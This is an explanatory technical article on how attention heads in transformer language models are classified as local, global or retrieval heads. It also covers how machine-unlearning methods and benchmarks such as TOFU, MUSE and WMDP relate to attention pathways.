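# Local and global attention heads in transformers, and unlearning aimed at attention pathways

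## What do attention heads do, and what is unlearning?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current ones are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Inside a transformer, small units called attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones.

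Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The knowledge might be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted novel or facts useful for making a weapon. Most unlearning methods adjust a model's weights without regard to what each part of the network does, but several methods from 2025 and 2026 target attention. The hope is that a model needs particular connections between words to state a particular fact, so weakening those connections would stop it from stating that fact without changing its other behavior.

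A model can give a fact in two ways. If the prompt contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and then asks for the capital, the model only has to find the answer in the prompt, which is in-context retrieval. If the prompt contains only the question, the model has to produce the answer from its weights, which is parametric recall. Attention heads take part in both, because even in parametric recall, information from the question has to reach the position where the answer begins. Unlearning targets parametric recall. Ideally, a model that has unlearned a fact can still read it from a document in the prompt.

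### From tokens to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often 4,096 long in mid-sized models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately.

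Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes to the stream stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

The feed-forward block expands the incoming vector with one matrix multiplication, applies a simple non-linear function, and shrinks the result back with another. Researchers often interpret this as a memory. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each hidden unit responds to some pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector in proportion to that response. This makes feed-forward blocks an obvious candidate for where facts are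 stored, which complicates unlearning through attention.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by one more matrix to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. Because each block only adds to the stream, each logit is a sum of terms from each head, each feed-forward block and the original token, although a normalisation step complicates this slightly. Researchers can therefore ask how much one head contributed to a particular token's score.

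### One attention head

A head has four weight matrices, the attention projections $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, for queries, keys, values and outputs. At the current position $i$, with residual-stream vector $x_i$, the head computes a query $x_iW_Q$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $x_jW_K$. The match score between the two positions is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the head's dimension $d_h$, and an operation with the name softmax turns the scores into weights:

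$$s_{ij}=\frac{(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to one. Positions after $i$ get a score of minus infinity and hence a weight of zero, so the head cannot use later tokens. Dividing by the square root keeps the scores in a sensible range. Vaswani and colleagues used heads of 64 dimensions, where the dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance entries has a standard deviation of 8. Dividing by $\sqrt{64}=8$ reduces it to 1.

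Suppose three positions are available and their match scores are 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 9.39 gives attention weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. With a lead of only two points, the first position gets nearly four fifths of the attention. The other two still get some, because softmax never gives exactly zero to a position the mask allows.

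The weights settle where the head reads from. What it copies depends on the other two matrices:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$$

Each term in this sum belongs to one attention edge, the link from position $i$ to one position $j$ in one head. The edge's contribution is the attention weight times the value $x_jW_V$ times the output projection $W_O$, and the head's output is the sum of these contributions. An attention pathway is a set of edges thought to carry a particular piece of information.

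An edge's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the size of the vector that the weight multiplies. Suppose that in the example above the first position's transformed value, $x_jW_VW_O$, has length 0.5 and the second position's has length 8. The first edge adds a vector of length about 0.4 and the second adds one of length about 0.85, even though the first has more than seven times the weight. Ferrando and colleagues point out that heat maps of attention overlook the size of these vectors, since they show only the weights.

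Even the full contribution includes only what the edge writes directly. Later layers read that vector and may amplify or cancel it, so researchers have to intervene on an edge to find out whether it matters for an answer. Two different operations both "block an edge", and they can give different results. Setting the first match score to minus infinity raises the remaining weights from 0.11 to 0.5 each, so the head copies much more from the other two positions. Deleting the first contribution from the sum, without changing the weights, leaves the other two edges as they were.

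Where a head reads and what it copies are mathematically separable. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies once those weights are fixed. Elhage and colleagues also show that the heads in a layer are independent of each other. The usual formula joins their results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, but this is exactly equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head and letting each head add its own output to the residual stream.

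The original transformer had 8 heads per attention layer. Llama-2-7B, an open Meta model used in many unlearning experiments, has 1,024 heads in total. Heads differ considerably in how far back they attend. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong et al., 2025) distinguishes local heads, which on average attend to nearby tokens, from global heads, which on average attend to tokens far back.

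### What an unlearning method optimises

Unlearning starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose knowledge should go, and the retain set holds examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, write the standard objective as

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}[L_F]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain set}}[L_R]$$

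where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L_F$ is a forget loss that falls as the unwanted knowledge fades, $L_R$ is a retain loss that rises as useful behaviour drifts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary next-token training loss or a penalty on the gap between the new model's next-token probabilities and the old model's. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss.

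The ideal is a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. This is infeasible for a large model because pretraining costs too much to repeat, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that outside auditors cannot access a company's training data. The ideal still defines how a model should behave after unlearning. A model that never saw an author's biography will still guess at the author's birthplace, so one that refuses to answer, or answers in gibberish, departs from the ideal and may reveal that there is something to find.

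Three forget losses are often used as baselines. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary training loss on the forget set, so each training step makes the unwanted answer less probable. Because log-probability has no lower bound, the loss keeps favoring a lower probability even when the answer is already very unlikely, and continued training can damage the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead minimises $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the unwanted answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original one, and $\beta$ is a constant. When training starts, $r=1$ and the gradient with respect to the answer's log-probability is as large as in gradient ascent. It approaches zero as $r$ shrinks.

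Representation misdirection (RMU) trains the model with a loss on the activations at one chosen layer. On forget-set text, one term of the loss pushes these activations towards a large vector in a fixed random direction, which garbles the input to every later layer. On retain-set text, a second term keeps them close to the original model's activations.

Gradient ascent and NPO act on output probabilities, while RMU acts on the residual stream. None of the three specifically targets attention edges, and in each method, training determines which of the permitted weights change.

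### Low-rank adapters

Freezing the model and training a small addition limits what training can change. In *LoRA* (2021), Hu, Shen and colleagues replaced a weight matrix $W$ with $W+BA$, with the addition $BA$ scaled by a constant $\alpha/r$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training updates only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially matches the original.

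A low-rank adapter has far fewer parameters than the matrix it adapts. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters, while the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or one for every 256 in the original. Across a whole model, the adapters can still add up to millions of parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites over 16 million trainable parameters for LLaMA-2-70B, roughly 0.02% of its 70 billion.

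An update with few parameters can still have a large effect. A rank-8 update responds to only eight directions in the incoming vector and changes the result along only eight, but if ordinary text uses those directions heavily, the update will affect the model's behavior broadly.

Hu and colleagues put their adapters only on the attention projections and left the feed-forward blocks frozen, so the technique looks well suited to unlearning through attention. However, they treat $W_Q$ as one matrix for the whole layer, although its output divides into heads. A standard adapter on it can therefore alter every head in that layer, and confining the change to selected heads takes an extra constraint. Users can also subtract $BA$ to recover the original weights, which is convenient for switching between tasks but a drawback for unlearning, because it restores the forgotten knowledge. Anyone who keeps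 the adapter separate from the base model also still has that knowledge, since the base model is unchanged.

### How researchers test unlearning

The most common test is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced in *TOFU* (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. In a first trial, 50 invented authors were oddly uniform, with most birth years between 1970 and 1980 and book titles full of "tides" and "shadows", so they fixed each author's birthplace, genre and other attributes in advance. Fine-tuning teaches a model all 4,000 answers, and the unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors, which gives forget sets of 40, 200 or 400 questions (*Distribution Preference Optimization*, 2025). Further questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts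 check for damage to knowledge increasingly distant from the target.

Because these people are invented, facts about them weren't in any model's pretraining data. Researchers can therefore make the ideal comparison, which is usually too expensive, by comparing the unlearned model with the same base model fine-tuned on only the other authors. However, the model learns these facts in a short final burst of training, so its weights may not store them the way they store facts from pretraining.

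ROUGE-L recall, the simplest of TOFU's measures, is based on the longest sequence of words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer. The words must be in the same order but need not be adjacent, and the score is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference. If the reference is "her father was a florist in Baku" and the model writes "her father worked as a florist", the shared sequence is "her father a florist", and the score is 4/7, about 0.57. A refusal, a wrong answer and a string of nonsense can all score near zero.

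The Truth Ratio looks at probabilities instead:

$$R=\frac{\text{average over wrong answers of }P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the true answer, each $\hat a$ is a false variant with the same form, and the exponents correct for length in tokens. A model that knows the answer has a low ratio, while one that doesn't should have a ratio near 1. The details vary between papers. For example, *GUARD* (2025) uses a geometric mean over the wrong answers, while Maini and colleagues use an arithmetic mean.

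*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines Forget Quality as the p-value of a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test compares the unlearned model's Truth Ratios on the forget set with those of the ideal, a model trained without that set. A p-value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, and a tiny one is strong evidence that they differ. A model that unlearns too much, rating the true answer as far less likely than the false ones, also scores badly.

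Forget Quality scores for 2 authors and for 20 authors are not comparable, because the same gap gives a much lower p-value in a larger sample. A largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400. Some papers report the base-10 logarithm, which would turn these two values into −0.4 and −6.6. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that the score also depends heavily on whether the test uses the original answer or a paraphrase as its reference.

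Model Utility measures how well the model retains what it should not forget. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores (answer probability, ROUGE-L and a rescaled Truth Ratio on each of the three non-target sets), so a single score near zero pulls the whole measure close to zero. Zare Zade and colleagues add measures of meaning and repetitiveness to Model Utility, and replace Forget Quality with "Forget Efficacy", which combines several signs of forgetting without reference to a retrained model. On their version of Model Utility, gradient ascent with an ordinary retain loss took Llama-2-7B from 76 to 67 when it had to forget 2 authors and to 29 when it had to forget 10. NPO scored 57 with 10 authors, which fits the way its loss pushes less as forgetting proceeds, but is still a large drop from 76.

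MUSE uses real text, with one forget set of news and one of books. It measures verbatim memorisation by giving the model the opening of a passage and using ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the original. It measures knowledge memorisation with questions about the content. Both test parametric recall, because the model has to supply the answer from its weights, though the verbatim test includes a long cue in the prompt. A third measure, privacy leakage, checks how well an attacker can tell forget-set passages from similar text outside the training data, relative to the same attack on a retrained model. The best value is zero, and a large departure in either direction counts as failure.

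WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option questions on hazardous subjects such as biology and cyberattacks, so guessing scores 25%. Researchers normally report it alongside MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, because a model that has lost its general competence will also fail WMDP. In experiments by Zare Zade and colleagues on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU cut accuracy on biology from 64.3% to 31.2% and on cyberattacks from 44.8% to 28.2%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Another method, SSD, lowered the cyberattack score to 35.0% but also lowered MMLU to 40.7%. RMU's WMDP scores are close to guessing, with little measured loss of general competence, but a multiple-choice score cannot show whether the knowledge was removed, leaving nothing recoverable in the weights, or only suppressed, making it harder to elicit.

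## How are local heads told apart from global heads?

The simplest way to sort attention heads is to measure how far back each one attends on average. At a single position, this means multiplying each attention weight by the distance to the token that receives it and adding up the results. Li and colleagues average this sum over every position in the model's response, which gives the head's mean backward distance:

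$$d=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,(i-j)$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of response positions. Li and colleagues sort all of a model's heads by $d$ and group those at each end. For example, the lowest 30% form the local group, the highest 30% form the global group, and the rest belong to neither.

They applied this to Qwen3-4B-Base, an open Alibaba model without instruction training, on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. After the model wrote out its answer, they recorded the attention weights in a single pass over the problem and answer together. The numbers in these problems are in the prompt or in steps the model has already written, so the measurements mostly describe in-context retrieval.

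Averaging the attention maps within each group produced two patterns. Each row is a current position and each column is an earlier token, so attention to nearby tokens lies close to the diagonal. The local heads' map has a sawtooth edge along the diagonal. Within a stock phrase such as "by the way", attention stays within a few tokens, but at the start of a new phrase it jumps further back and then returns to nearby tokens. The global heads' map has vertical stripes, each marking a token that many later positions attend to. Li and colleagues interpret the jumps as preplan positions and the striped tokens as anchors. This interpretation depends on what the heads do with the tokens they attend to.

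### Attention sinks

Suppose three heads attend from position 200 of a text. Head A puts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on tokens at distances 1, 2 and 5, so its mean backward distance is 1.6. Head B puts 0.6 on a token 120 back and 0.4 on the previous token, for a mean of 72.4. Head C puts 0.9 on the first token of the text, 199 back, and 0.1 on the previous token, for a mean of 179.2.

Head C comes out as the most global of the three, but it may have little effect. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to assign all its weight even when nothing in the text matches its query. The first token can receive this weight because every later position can attend to it. A token that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink. Head C gives the first token nine tenths of its attention, but if that token's transformed value is small, the head adds almost nothing from it to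 the residual stream.

Sinks take up a lot of attention. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, went to the first token of the sentence. In some heads the average was over 97%. They took the first token to be a default target when no other token was relevant. They noted that this fits earlier findings, partly from translation models, that many individual heads have little effect on performance.

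Attention to the first token inflates mean backward distance, because no token is further away. At position 200, a head that spread its attention evenly over the whole text would score 99.5, well below head C. A sink head's score also rises by almost one with every additional token, so it depends heavily on the length of the text. In a model like GPT-2 small, sorting heads by raw distance would to a considerable extent sort them by how much weight they put on the first token.

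Published rankings often count attention to sinks. The formula that Li and colleagues use treats the first token like any other. Aggarwal (2026), in *Prism Transformer*, averages the same measure over each layer to compare small models with different numbers of heads per layer. Aggarwal counts only positions in the second half of a 1,024-token text, because early tokens have nothing distant to attend to and would make any head seem local. This correction is sensible, but it doesn't address sinks. Over those positions, a head fixed on the first token would have an average distance of 767.5 tokens, compared with about 384 for a head with evenly spread attention.

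Vig and Belinkov left first-token attention out of their analysis. If we do the same for head C and rescale what remains, its weight on the previous token rises from 0.1 to 1 and its mean backward distance falls from 179.2 to 1.0, which makes it the most local of the three. But this result uses only a tenth of the head's attention. When they measured how spread out attention was, Vig and Belinkov rescaled the weights in the same way but also excluded positions where more than 90% of the attention went to the first token, because the small remainder would have had too much influence.

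Leaving out the first token may not be enough, either. Li and colleagues found that commas, full stops and line breaks also attract extra attention across many layers and heads. They hypothesize that the model gathers information at these boundaries and passes it on. But default attention to common, uninformative tokens could produce a similar pattern. A sink also appears as a vertical stripe, so the attention map alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

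*Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (2026) bases its unlearning method on fixed sets of local and global heads and describes the global heads as retrieving distant tokens. A sink head in the global set would not fit that description.

### Attention inside a window

Another approach is to ask what share of a head's attention falls on recent tokens. Clark and colleagues studied attention by distance in 2019 in BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, adapted their analysis into a single score. They add up a head's attention at each distance over a set of long texts and divide by the total, so that $p(k)$ is the share at distance $k$. The score is the share inside a window of $W$ tokens:

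$$s=\sum_{k=0}^{W-1}p(k)$$

A head that attends only within the window scores 1, and one that attends only beyond it scores 0. Unlike the mean, this score doesn't give extra weight to extremely distant tokens. But it still counts a sink as distant once the text is longer than the window.

Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, treat sinks the opposite way. Their window has 128 tokens, of which 112 are the most recent and 16 are the first in the text. They include those 16 because earlier work by Xiao and colleagues had shown that a model restricted to recent tokens and a few initial ones could still write fluent text. The choice of measure barely affects heads A and B, but it completely changes the result for head C:

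| Measure at position 200 | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean backward distance | 1.6 | 72.4 | 179.2 |
| Mean backward distance, first token left out | 1.6 | 72.4 | 1.0 |
| Share of attention on the latest 112 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share on the latest 112 and first 16 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The right treatment depends on the purpose. Donhauser and colleagues want to know which heads can work without the middle of a long text, and head C can. But if the window contained only recent tokens, head C would have to move all its attention to the previous token, and the contribution of that edge would grow tenfold. Removing the sink can therefore make a harmless head disruptive.

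Ghaddar and colleagues tested how well scores like these predict which heads can be restricted without hurting a model's performance. They ranked heads from local to global and limited the most local ones to the latest 1,024 tokens. They then measured in-context retrieval by asking the model to find a piece of information planted in a text of up to 32,000 tokens. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 99.1. When heads were chosen by window share, the model scored 84.4 with half of them restricted and 22.6 with three quarters restricted.

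A variant of the score did better by accounting for how much each attention weight affects the model's loss. It multiplies the weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, squares the result, and then calculates the share inside the window as before. With half the heads restricted, this raised performance from 84.4 to 89.3 in Qwen3-8B and from 12.3 to 76.4 in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The size of the second gain suggests that some heads are important for finding distant tokens even though they put little attention on them, and so that a head's average attention is a poor guide to whether the model needs it to attend far away.

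BOSCH itself doesn't rank heads at all. It tries out combinations of restricted heads and keeps those that preserve performance, which gave 90.3 for Qwen3-8B with half the heads restricted and 72.7 with three quarters. Some of this advantage could come from the search using the same kind of planted-information task as the test. But BOSCH also came out ahead on LongBench, a broader set of long-text tasks, where it scored 41.8 with half the heads restricted and the best ranking scored 34.7. (The unmodified model scored 57.1.)

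When Ghaddar and colleagues raised the share of restricted heads from a quarter to a half, the search left out between 26% and 30% of the heads in the smaller set, whereas a fixed ranking would have kept them all. Putting the missing heads back into the larger set, in place of randomly chosen ones, lowered the score of Qwen3-8B from 90.3 to 79.5. The effect of restricting a particular head thus depends on which other heads are restricted.

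### Heads that change from one token to the next

Donhauser and colleagues label each head separately for every query, whereas the methods described so far give it one label for all texts. A head is local for a query if at least 60% of its attention falls inside their 128-token window, and long-context otherwise.

In Llama 3-8B, some heads were local more than 95% of the time, others were local less than half the time, and a third group switched between local and global behavior. On long-context benchmarks, the researchers could treat up to about 60% of heads as permanently local without lowering the scores. Choosing the local heads separately for each token raised that limit to about 90%, so many heads evidently need distant tokens only occasionally.

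Two heads can have almost the same mean backward distance but behave quite differently. A head that attends to the previous token nine times out of ten and to a token 500 back the rest of the time has a mean of 50.9, while a head that always attends 51 tokens back has a mean of 51.

Checking the 60% rule exactly requires the match score for every token, which defeats the purpose if the aim is to save computation. Donhauser and colleagues therefore estimate the distant part with a method they name query-adaptive attention, or QAdA. It treats the match scores of the $n$ tokens outside the window as if they followed a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The total of their exponentials, which softmax needs, is then approximately

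$$n\,e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

QAdA estimates the mean and variance from summary statistics of the keys, so it doesn't need to go through the distant tokens one by one. The estimate can miss a single distant token with an exceptionally high score, which might be the token a retrieval head is attending to. Even so, QAdA matched or beat a fixed choice of heads in most of the tests. The exception was Qwen2-7B on texts of 16,000 tokens, where the unmodified model also did badly.

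One of their experiments comes close to testing parametric recall. They kept a long text in the prompt but replaced the question about it with a request to describe large language models in a few sentences, which the model could answer from its weights. Outside the first layer, nearly all heads then became local at nearly every position. Heads that attend far back when the answer is in a distant passage may therefore stay local when the answer comes from the weights.

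Prompt length also affects which heads count as local. If a test of parametric recall uses a 20-token question, the whole question fits inside a 112-token window, so every head would count as local. Mean backward distance would still rank the heads, but differences of a few tokens would decide the order, which could differ from the order for long texts. For unlearning, it would be safer to measure heads on the kind of question the model is supposed to stop answering.

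### Streaming heads and retrieval heads

DuoAttention, a 2024 method by Xiao and colleagues for saving memory on long texts, divides heads into streaming heads and retrieval heads. A streaming head uses only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while a retrieval head keeps access to the whole text. Donhauser and colleagues note that DuoAttention learns this division by gradient descent and then keeps it fixed. Head C attends to the first token and the previous one, so it would be a good candidate for a streaming head, even though it has the largest mean backward distance.

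Other researchers define retrieval heads more narrowly, as heads that copy needed information from earlier text. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, looked for them by hiding a random passphrase in a long text and asking the model for it. A head qualified if its largest attention weight at the answer position fell on the passphrase in more than a tenth of the trials, on average. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 4.1% to 8.5% of heads qualified.

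There are far fewer retrieval heads than the 30% of heads that a distance ranking labels global. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 1,024 heads, so the ranking labels about 307 of them global. Bayram found 87 retrieval heads in this model. Even if all 87 were in the global group, they would make up only about 28% of it.

The narrower label depends on the measure too. Bayram repeated the search with a stricter score, based on attention from the answer tokens back to the passphrase. The two methods selected the same number of heads, but the heads selected by both made up only 47% of their combined set in OLMo-2-7B and 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. Bayram's central findings held under both measures, so the category can still be useful, but a claim about an individual head needs more support than selection by one method.

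### What a nearby position contains

A head that attends to a nearby token can still pick up information from far away. By the middle of the network, heads in earlier layers have already copied content between positions, so the vector at the previous position may include information from several paragraphs back.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured this mixing in BERT. They first plotted how much attention each head gave to each relative position, and found that early layers mostly attended to preceding tokens and later layers to following ones. Then they used gradients to trace each head's output back to the original words. From about the fifth layer on, the contributions of the original words were spread much more evenly over the sentence than the attention weights were. Their texts had at most 64 tokens, so the distances were short, but the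 same reasoning applies to longer texts.

Pascual and colleagues use "local" to describe what a head does with the vectors it receives from the previous layer, and "global" to describe how its output depends on the original input. The same head has both a local and a global pattern in this sense, whereas Li and colleagues put each head in at most one of the two groups.

In both in-context retrieval and parametric recall, a local head can help carry distant information. If a global head copies a name to a nearby position and a local head then moves it to where the answer begins, the answer depends on both heads. Blocking only long attention edges could miss the second step.

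### Drawing the line

Mean backward distance is continuous, so the 30% cutoff can separate heads with nearly equal distances. If a model's 1,000 heads are ranked from shortest to longest distance, the 300th and 301st might differ by a fraction of a token, yet only the 300th counts as local. A percentage cutoff also labels the same share of heads "global" in every model, so the top 30% would be "global" even if every head attended within 20 tokens.

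Some evidence suggests that the groups are useful anyway. Li and colleagues used attention patterns to decide which tokens should get extra weight when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The model's average score on five maths benchmarks was 39.2 when they took the patterns from the local and global groups, compared with 37.1 after ordinary training. When they averaged the patterns over all heads, the score was only 36.5, apparently because averaging loses information that the separate groups preserve.

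The choice of layers had just as large an effect. The score of 39.2 came from layers in the middle third of the network, and the same method scored 35.1 with layers sampled from the whole network. These results support separating heads by distance for this purpose in those layers, but they don't show a natural boundary at 30%. Varying the cutoff would show whether the conclusions depend on it.

A head can also be local by design. Some models, including Mistral 7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, have sliding-window layers, in which a mask gives zero weight to every token beyond a fixed distance. Whatever it has learned, a head in such a layer cannot have a mean backward distance above $W-1$, where $W$ is the window size in tokens. A learned local head in an ordinary layer can attend to the whole text but puts most of its weight on nearby tokens, so a different prompt or further training could make it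 attend further back.

Imposing a window on a model trained without one has different effects from training the model with it. When Ghaddar and colleagues restricted half the layers of Qwen3-8B, spaced at regular intervals, its score on the planted-information test fell from 99.1 to 19.0. When they instead restricted half the heads, chosen by window share, the score was 84.4. The scores differed because each layer of the original model mixed heads that relied on distant tokens with heads that didn't. In a model designed with sliding-window layers, long-range attention has to develop in the remaining layers. Ranking all of that model's heads together would partly recover the layout of the architecture, so a study of learned behavior should rank heads only within the full-attention layers.

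## Do long-range heads retrieve information from earlier text?

A head can attend far back without retrieving anything, as attention sinks show. To find heads that do retrieve, researchers usually use the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide a sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. The test measures in-context retrieval if the model could not already know the answer.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to score every head in a model. One of their needles gives eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if its largest attention weight falls on that same token in the needle. The retrieval score is the share of the needle for which the head gets credit:

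$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens credited to head $h$. A head that attends to the right token for nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. They counted any head with an average above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

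A head that attends only to a sink scores zero under this rule, however far back the sink is. But the rule can miss heads that copy. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token and 0.4 on the correct needle token, it gets no credit, although it may copy much from the needle. The score also doesn't measure what the head writes to the residual stream, so a high score only suggests copying.

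Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in every long-context model they studied, from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. They report that under 5% of heads are retrieval heads, though their detailed results give 3% to 6%. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. Most global heads are therefore not retrieval heads by this test either.

Mostly the same heads retrieved information after further training. Each head's retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between Llama-2-7B and a version trained further to handle 80,000 tokens, and between base models and their chat versions. Correlations between model families were below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining. However, the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models trained separately with the same recipe might also have a low correlation.

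The share of retrieval heads also depends on the number and width of a model's attention heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compares models of the same size that differ only in these two respects. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads made up a larger share of the total. These models also retrieved information better from long texts.

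### Masking retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues tested whether these heads cause retrieval by masking the highest-scoring ones and repeating the needle test with new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less.

With a few heads masked, the model gave incomplete answers, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, it wrote fluent but false answers, such as recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Unmasked models sometimes made up answers too, and in those cases the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token.

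Bayram got a cleaner result with the random-passphrase test, masking heads by setting their output to zero. In OLMo-2-7B, masking 87 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 58 retrieval heads cut accuracy only to 58%, and the random control again had no effect. The remaining accuracy in Qwen may come from retrieval heads that Bayram's detector missed, since his two detectors picked out largely different heads in that model.

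Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on more ordinary tasks. They took news articles too recent for the model to have learned, had GPT-4 write a question and answer about a paragraph from each, and put the articles in the prompt. Masking retrieval heads reduced the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two reported conditions. Masking random heads had no significant effect.

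Masking retrieval heads affected reasoning mainly when the model wrote out its steps. Wu and colleagues tested this on MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and MuSiQue (questions that each need several facts). Masking barely changed the model's scores when it gave only an answer. When it reasoned step by step first, masking lowered its scores considerably, and the model often overlooked information in the question. To reason in steps, the model has to keep referring to the question and its own earlier steps, which is a form of in-context retrieval.

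Wu and colleagues take the answer-only result to mean that the model was relying on knowledge stored in its weights, mainly in the feed-forward blocks. If so, a model can still recall such knowledge after losing its retrieval heads. MMLU is the most convincing case, because many of its questions ask for facts that the prompt doesn't contain. GSM8K is weaker evidence, because a model of this size probably solves few of the problems without writing out steps, so its score would have little room to fall.

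### How retrieval heads use position

Most current models encode position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. In a head with 128 dimensions and a RoPE base of 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Because fast pairs repeat their angles every few tokens, slower pairs are needed to distinguish nearby tokens from distant ones.

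Bayram found that retrieval heads depend on the slow pairs. Across 30 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions cut accuracy from 100% to 17.5%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing only the 16 slowest cut accuracy to about 31%. The effect was in the same direction in all five models tested, from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

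Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions damaged retrieval more selectively in OLMo than in Qwen. It raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text by 0.9% in OLMo and 10% in Qwen.

In Mistral-7B, applying the change to 31% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, while applying it to all of them lowered accuracy by 69 points. Masking a few heads and seeing no effect is therefore weak evidence that those heads play no part.

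### Different tests find different heads

The copying rule only counts exact matches, so it can miss a head that finds a relevant passage which the model then paraphrases. Two later methods instead add up all the attention that a head gives to the relevant passage:

$$S_h=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\;\sum_{j\in C}a_{ij}$$

$C$ is the set of positions in the relevant passage, and $P$ is the set of positions from which the researchers measure attention. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measure attention from the question's tokens, which follow the text. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) measure it from the model's response tokens and call the highest-scoring heads contextual heads.

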